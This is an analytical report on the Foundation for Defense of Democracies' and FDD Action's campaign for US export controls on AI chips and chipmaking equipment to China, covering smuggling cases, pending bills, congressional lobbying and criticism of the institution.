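The known cases are a good argument for targeted enforcement. In Epoch AI's list of allegations, Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of 282,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90%. Small dealers may be underrepresented because they are harder to notice, but shutting down a few large networks could probably stop much of the trade. A wider ban, by contrast, gives smugglers more to sell. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 to tighter controls.

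But enforcement can't fully replace the bans. If Washington allowed the sales, smuggling would fall, but China could end up with more chips. The licences BIS had granted by May 2026 covered more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025.

Burnham also wants Congress to restrict Chinese firms wherever they are. A Chinese firm operating in America can buy advanced chips there without a licence, so it can get them without an illegal export. Megaspeed is a better example of this gap than the Super Micro case, in which the servers allegedly went through a front company abroad. According to McGuire, one of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The ADVERSARIES Act, the bill on this subject that FDD Action endorsed in April, would only make BIS study the gap.

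### Megaspeed

People often confuse two accusations against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. One is that it rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, which the rules generally allowed until November 2026. The other is that it sent chips to China, which would have been illegal.

McGuire describes how Megaspeed got its chips, relying largely on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips.

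The evidence that chips went to China is less direct. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 could be due to diverted chips or incomplete records, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

Nvidia said in a statement carried by Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025) that it had visited Megaspeed's facilities repeatedly and found "no evidence of diversion". Yet according to McGuire, Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list six months earlier. The listing suggests that Nvidia had doubts about the customer, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

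Haslam (2026) reported on 17 November, in *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, that the Justice and Commerce Departments were investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce Department then added the company to the Entity List, an administrative decision and not a verdict. At the hearing on 3 December, senators pressed Huang on how many chips Megaspeed had received, and he gave no figure. He said he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time and could not answer for where Nvidia's customers resold its chips. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed at least a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, but investigators have yet to establish what the company knew.

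Neither FDD nor FDD Action appears to have published a response to the Megaspeed affair by early December. The affair fits Burnham's complaint in March about industry policing itself, since Nvidia's own inspections were the main assurance that the chips had not been moved. Location verification might have found any chips that went to China, but it would not have detected Chinese customers using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

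### Renting chips from abroad

FDD's remedy for remote access is the Remote Access Security Act, which FDD Action (2026) endorsed on 25 June. Connor Pfeiffer, who runs its government relations, said the bill would put cloud access under "the same rules as a physical shipment".

The Remote Access Security Act would only authorize BIS to control remote access, and BIS would still have to decide what to restrict. The Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly give BIS this authority, according to *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass the bill. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the new authority would apply where the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

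The think tank IAPS wants the authority to be broader, and its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. From the industry's side, Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns of disruption, because cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

The administration acted before Congress, with a November rule that controls the sale of chips to data centres with large Chinese customers rather than the rental of those chips. This avoids the doubt about BIS's authority, but the rule depends on what the seller knows, and the Megaspeed case shows how little a seller may know or admit to knowing.

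Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries has an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, if the exporter reports the transactions. So American cloud companies can keep building in Malaysia more easily than their local competitors. The separate restriction on serving Chinese customers applies to data centres everywhere.

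FDD still has a reason to want the bill, because the administration can withdraw its own rule and officials reportedly disagreed a good deal over how strict to be. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, cites reports that the Commerce Department preferred a more lenient approach. He also says Beijing might retaliate, perhaps with rare earths.

### Chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act is the most ambitious of the proposals. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days from the president's signature to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology.

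At FDD Action's April briefing, Ryan Fedasiuk argued that lithography was the best target. China needs memory, advanced packaging and logic chips (the processors themselves) to make AI hardware, and he thought Congress could do little about the first two. But Chinese factories depend on ASML's DUV lithography machines to make logic chips. They imported hundreds of these machines in 2023 and 2024, at roughly $100 million each. ASML's engineers have to service the machines constantly, so he thought a ban on servicing could make Huawei's existing machines useless within a few years.

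This is plausible, but the briefing's summary gives no engineering evidence for "a few years". Chinese factories could take parts from some machines to keep others running, and the ban would give them a strong reason to train their own technicians. Memory shortages also limit Huawei most right now, so fewer logic chips might not reduce its output much at first. The restrictions would matter more as China's memory production improves.

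The main objections come from the countries that would have to comply. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China in 2026, and the bill would also affect Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill also raises a question of sovereignty for the Dutch and Japanese governments, since Washington would set a deadline for their export policy and take over part of it if they missed the deadline. If they resented this enough, their companies might try to replace the American parts in their machines, which would weaken Washington's leverage. Beijing also denounced the American measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

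FDD Action replies that one-sided controls are worse, because American companies lose sales and China buys the same equipment elsewhere. This partly answers Triolo's complaint about lost revenue. The bill would take Chinese customers away from foreign competitors, though it wouldn't restore the American companies' lost sales.

Negotiators have already weakened the provision that FDD Action considered most important. Faisal reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so outright. This would work much like a ban if BIS refused nearly every request, but if BIS judged requests case by case, a president could use the permissions in bargaining, which is what Fedasiuk and Singleton wanted to avoid.

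### Congressional review and distillation

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to review and block future licences for other advanced chips. The version now before Congress also covers remote access. Pottinger had asked for the decision to sell H200s to be reversed, but the bill doesn't do that.

That power may be weak if Congress has to pass a joint resolution, as it does to stop an arms sale, because the president can veto it. The ban on Blackwells could also be short-lived. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, before Trump's term ends, so the law might not keep the policy in place across administrations, which is what FDD Action wants from legislation.

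FDD Action supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act as a response to distillation. The government would publish a list of companies that extract abilities from American models, and could then put them on the Entity List or cut them off from the American financial system. Singleton calls distillation an end run around export controls. Proving who did it is difficult, because a developer collecting training data can look much like an ordinary heavy user. The Entity List would add little pressure on a company that already can't buy the best chips, so the financial sanctions are the more serious threat.

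### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Most of these proposals have their best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In April FDD Action asked Congress to put the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH Acts into legislation of this kind. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

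Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). McGuire expects all three measures to pass by the end of the year.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 |
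|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Leaders of both chambers agreed to attach it to the NDAA; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Same |
| MATCH Act | Same, with the weaker rule on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House on 12 January; not yet law, but AI OVERWATCH includes related language |
| Bills on fines, informants, time limits and BIS staff | On the House Foreign Affairs Committee's agenda in April; not among the three bills for the NDAA |
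| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Same as the bills on fines and staff |

Congress is therefore closer to passing new restrictions than to paying for their enforcement. Under the Chip Security Act, BIS could learn that thousands of chips have gone missing, but it would still need people to find them. Nvidia may do some of the tracking itself, which would again leave the government relying on the company to watch its own customers. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits.

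## Work in Congress, allies and critics

FDD usually first states a position in a published brief or in testimony to a committee. FDD Action then presents it to congressional staff, endorses bills that would put it into law, and collects signatures for it from other organisations. In April 2026, a committee vote took place six days after FDD Action briefed staff.

### April 2026

Jack Burnham's March brief drew attention to the Super Micro smuggling case, which Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk cited in a call with congressional staff on 16 April. According to FDD Action's *Secure Line*, these calls last 30 to 45 minutes and are open only to congressional staff, who can submit questions anonymously beforehand. FDD Action ended its summary of the call with a list of bills, identified by number, for Congress to advance.

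On 21 April FDD Action endorsed 15 bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would take up the next day. Its alert, *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup* (2026), urged committee members to vote for all of them, quoted Pottinger's January testimony to the committee, and linked to the summary of the call. A member could therefore hear much the same case from an invited witness, from an aide who had joined the call, and from lobbyists the day before the vote.

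The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a markup on 22 April, a session in which members amend bills and decide whether to send them to the full House. It approved the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking machines, by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), and also approved the other 21 measures on its agenda. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) calls the markup the largest on export controls in the history of Congress.

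This looks like a successful campaign, but the votes don't show that FDD Action caused the result. The seven measures it had not endorsed passed too, with slightly more support on average:

Endorsed bills: 599 yes votes ÷ 15 bills ≈ 40 per bill

Other measures: 296 yes votes ÷ 7 measures ≈ 42 per measure

FDD Action may simply have backed more contentious bills, since it had endorsed the two with the closest votes. The bill with the closest vote, 25 to 19, would let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules themselves. Lobbying could most easily have affected that vote, because the bill would have failed if three supporters had changed sides.

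The MATCH Act also had support before FDD Action's call. Its sponsors introduced it on 2 April, and *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. A subcommittee had held a hearing on chipmaking tools the previous November. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony given there, called controls on this equipment the United States' most decisive leverage in its technology competition with China. FDD's list of testimonies has no entry for that hearing.

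Members of Congress were hearing similar advice from others. On the day of FDD Action's call, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator told the House select committee on China to "hold the line on export controls", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The CIA, the NSA and the State and Energy Departments have also given the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence Committees a joint classified briefing on the controls. FDD Action may have reassured hesitant members or given them useful arguments, but proving this would require evidence such as a member who changed position after the call or bill text that FDD had drafted.

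FDD Action's choice of bills reveals more than the votes do. Of the 22 measures, it endorsed 13 of the 15 led by Republicans but only two of the seven led by Democrats. One of the five Democratic bills it left out, from Greg Stanton of Arizona, passed 43 to 0. It would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well the chip controls against China have worked. Such a report would help Congress apply Singleton's own test of friction and time, though leaving the bill off its list doesn't mean FDD Action opposed it.

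### What FDD's witnesses asked for

FDD's testimony on China concentrated on AI chips only recently. FDD's *Congressional Testimonies* lists four appearances in 2022, on terrorism, Russian disinformation, Iran and Americans' private data. A later list, FDD's *Legislative Testimonies*, has 50 entries from November 2023 to April 2026, and only one title mentions AI. Titles are a rough guide, because FDD often uses the name of the hearing, which the committee chooses. The main testimonies on China and technology were these:

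| Date | Committee | Witness | Main requests on chips or technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | House select committee on China | Matt Pottinger | Limit China's access to American technology, capital and data; enforce the October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 17 January 2024 | House Foreign Affairs | Matt Pottinger | Block American investment in whole Chinese sectors, including chips and AI |
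| 5 March 2025 | House Homeland Security | Craig Singleton | Screen investment, enforce export controls better, and stop federal purchases of several Chinese technologies |
| 23 July 2025 | Senate Small Business and Entrepreneurship | Emily de La Bruyère | Restrict Chinese companies in the American market; focus technology protection on military and government-funded research |
| 14 January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Matt Pottinger | Reverse the H200 decision and tighten chip and equipment controls |

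In February 2023 Pottinger wanted China to keep buying foreign chips. In his testimony, FDD's *The Chinese Communist Party’s Threat to America* (2023), he noted that China imported hundreds of billions of dollars' worth a year and called this "a dependence that Washington should work to sustain". He compared chips to oil and said the aim was to stop Beijing from becoming OPEC, not to cut off its supply. He considered the limits on chipmaking equipment and on skilled American workers the most important parts of the October 2022 rules, and he did not mention artificial intelligence.

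Three years later Pottinger was asking Congress to stop sales of AI chips and dismissing the idea that America could keep China dependent on them. This was compatible with his 2023 position, which concerned chips of every kind and sought to preserve China's dependence by withholding the chipmaking machines that would end it. But his priority had changed from the machines to AI chips.

In between, FDD focused mainly on investment. Pottinger was FDD's witness at the January 2024 hearing, alongside Jason Matheny of RAND and Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment. Members of both parties supported the sector-wide investment limits that FDD wanted, but a few Republicans, including Bill Huizenga and Warren Davidson, preferred sanctions on individual companies. Two weeks later, Elaine Dezenski, who heads FDD's Center on Economic and Financial Power, submitted a statement on investment, citing Pottinger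 in support of covering more sectors (Dezenski 2024).

Huizenga later led three bills that FDD Action supports, including the Chip Security Act. Another, on distillation, relies on a list of individual companies, an approach Pottinger had argued against for investment. FDD Action seems willing to accept a bill that restricts China whether or not it uses such a list.

*Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security*, the March 2025 testimony by FDD's Singleton, was mostly about Chinese products in America. None of its 28 recommendations mentions chips, while 11 concern lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to measure distance. Singleton did ask Congress to close "transshipment loopholes", but he meant Chinese technology that reaches America through third countries, the reverse of chip smuggling. He was testifying to a committee responsible for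 homeland security, which explains much of this emphasis.

De La Bruyère's testimony is harder to reconcile with FDD's later argument. In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, de La Bruyère (2025) argued that China is winning the technology competition "because it isn't racing". In her view, Beijing lets Americans pay for inventions, acquires the results cheaply, and then concentrates on applying them at scale. She said that China had used DeepSeek to match the performance of American AI leaders at a fraction of the price, and that AI's real reward would be in its applications.

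She therefore wanted Washington to shift from protecting American technology to protecting the American market. Companies that keep research or production in China would lose access to federal contracts and tax credits. She would still try to slow China's access to critical technology, but mainly in military-relevant and government-funded research. Her recommendations did not include stopping Nvidia's H20 sales, which the administration allowed to resume that month.

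If de La Bruyère is right, denying China the best chips matters less than Pottinger thinks. The hearing was about industrial espionage, which explains some of the difference, but they also disagree about how far behind China is. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag in 2026, which supports both Pottinger's claim that America leads and de La Bruyère's claim that the lead is small.

Dezenski testified before the House Select Committee on the CCP on 11 December 2025, three days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Pottinger's testimony the next month was the first from FDD to focus entirely on AI chips. This change was due at least as much to Trump's decision and the committee that called the hearing as to any plan at FDD.

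### The letter of June 2026

On 17 June, two months after the committee vote, FDD Action asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to add five measures on chips, remote access, chipmaking machines and distillation to the annual defence bill. Its letter, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), had 22 signatories.

Four of the letter's signatories were from FDD: Singleton, Mark Montgomery, Leah Siskind and Josh Birenbaum. Alexandria Paolozzi Moore signed for FDD Action, which led the effort, according to its *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). Pottinger did not sign. Other think tanks were also represented, with three signatories from the Hudson Institute, two from the Foundation for American Innovation, and one each from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Heritage Foundation and the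 Council on Foreign Relations. The letter lists affiliations only for identification, so a Heritage analyst's signature doesn't commit Heritage.

The signatories' case was close to Pottinger's. They named almost the same five inputs to AI as he had in January and called compute the foundation of the others. They also gave more direct evidence of military use than he did, citing news reports of restricted American chips in Chinese military systems. Those reports show that the military wants the chips, but not how much the chips add to its power.

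The signatories also had reasons besides AI to restrict lithography machines. They feared that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC could use the machines to take business from American and allied suppliers, and that Chinese chips with hidden kill switches might end up in American data centres.

Two signatories, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, lead groups concerned with AI safety. The letter's only safety argument is about China's use of AI, not AI itself. People who worry about dangerous AI can also support chip tracking because it would help governments see who has the compute to build powerful systems. This alliance may not extend much beyond chip tracking, since FDD Action also endorsed a bill to promote exports of American AI, which is less attractive to anyone who thinks the technology is spreading too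 fast.

### How FDD differs from its allies

FDD has less technical expertise on chips than some of the people it works with. FDD Action takes its main comparison of American and Chinese chips from McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, including his forecast that the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. On the April call, Fedasiuk of AEI explained the chip supply chain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony on chipmaking tools, concentrates on "the machines that make the machines", a subject that FDD's witnesses have usually covered in a few lines. FDD has done detailed research of its own on Chinese lidar, batteries and biotechnology, but on chips it mostly brings together other people's findings and explains what Congress could do about them.

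FDD's advantage is that its analysts have FDD Action to lobby for their proposals. The Council on Foreign Relations takes no institutional positions on policy, so McGuire speaks for himself. Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbies for chip controls, but it doesn't have FDD's long record of testimony on national security.

All these groups have had to decide how openly to oppose a Republican president. David Feith of Hudson, a former senior director on the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the administration had stated the right policy on chips but had not yet carried it out (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

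FDD's analysts have been about as direct. In the January testimony that FDD (2026) published, Pottinger credited Trump with starting the controls in his first term but asked Congress to overturn his H200 decision. Before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, Singleton warned that bargaining over the controls would be "superpower suicide". The June letter was milder. Its signatories complained that the controls had weakened over the past year but did not say who was responsible.

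FDD is more cautious on subjects other than chips. At the March 2025 hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that up to half of the remaining staff at the federal cybersecurity agency might lose their jobs, as the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) recorded in *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security*. Singleton's recommendations would give that agency more work but don't mention the cuts.

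FDD had also been close to the first Trump administration, which it advised on Iran. In 2017 the journalist Bari Weiss reported that FDD's pro-Trump direction had caused dissent among the staff and that at least two employees had left. Its opposition to the H200 sales is more notable given this history, because it could have damaged FDD's ties to Trump's administration.

### Criticism of the chip work

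Few people have criticised FDD's chip work in particular. Triolo, Castro and others object to export controls, and their arguments would apply equally to McGuire or Feith. The more personal attacks are aimed at China hawks as a group.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia called China hawks "shameful" in 2025. Robert Maness, a retired Air Force colonel with no stated connection to FDD, replied in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* (2025), that the real shame was in putting profit above patriotic duty. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but neither that interest nor Huang's insult shows who is right about the policy.

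Maness's evidence also shows that supporters of the controls sometimes use numbers loosely. He cited an official estimate that Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. FDD Action's briefing later put that year's shipments of just one Huawei model at 800,000. If the higher figure is right, Maness made the controls look considerably more effective than they were.

FDD doesn't seem to mind being called a China hawk. On the day FDD Action endorsed the 15 bills, the trade publication Inside AI Policy ran an article titled *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026), which FDD lists on its website under Singleton's name.

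Advocates of restraint in foreign policy have a more serious objection: they want the United States to rely less on military and economic pressure, partly because pressure can provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Pottinger answered this in 2023 by comparing the Chinese Communist Party to a shark that keeps eating until it bumps into a metal barrier. He said sharks don't take it personally when divers build a cage. He also recommended keeping high-level contacts with Beijing open to avoid miscalculation.

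The shark cage comparison works better for military deterrence than for chips, because it leaves out Beijing's ability to retaliate against export controls by restricting rare earths.

### Criticism of the institution

Most criticism of FDD concerns the Middle East. Journalists have often called it neoconservative, meaning that it favours using American power, including military force, to oppose hostile governments and support democracy. Lawrence Wilkerson, Colin Powell's former chief of staff at the State Department, accused it in 2018 of "pushing falsehood" in support of wars. Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, has called it an "anti-Muslim fringe organization". These charges are serious but irrelevant to estimates of how many chips Huawei can make.

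The political scientist John Mearsheimer and others have described FDD as part of the Israel lobby. The description has some basis, since FDD's original purpose was to improve Israel's image. Sima Vaknin-Gil, a director general of Israel's Ministry of Strategic Affairs, has also said that FDD works with the Israeli government. But people's views on Israel don't reliably predict their views on China. Mearsheimer himself has long argued that the United States should contain China's rise.

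The known donors are also mostly from FDD's earlier years. It received more than $20 million in contributions from 2008 to 2011, including about $15.9 million from its three largest donors: Home Depot co-founder Bernard Marcus ($10.7 million), investor Paul Singer ($3.6 million) and casino owner Sheldon Adelson ($1.5 million). None of the three was a chipmaker, but these figures predate the chip controls by more than a decade. American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so it is hard to find out who pays for the chip work now.

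The most specific allegation about FDD's funding came in 2018, when the Associated Press reported that the United Arab Emirates had sent $2.5 million to Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, through an intermediary and a Canadian company. Broidy then reportedly passed the money to FDD for a conference on Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. The Emirates were in a bitter dispute with Qatar at the time.

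FDD replied that it does not accept money from foreign governments. It said it had asked Broidy whether his funding was connected to one, or whether he had business contracts in the Gulf, and "He assured us that he did not." This reply explains what FDD knew but does not establish where the money came from. Taking a donor's word also looks careless for an organisation that specialises in tracing money through intermediaries. The allegation is a reason to want more disclosure from FDD, but it concerned Qatar and gives no indication that foreign money influenced FDD's work on chips.
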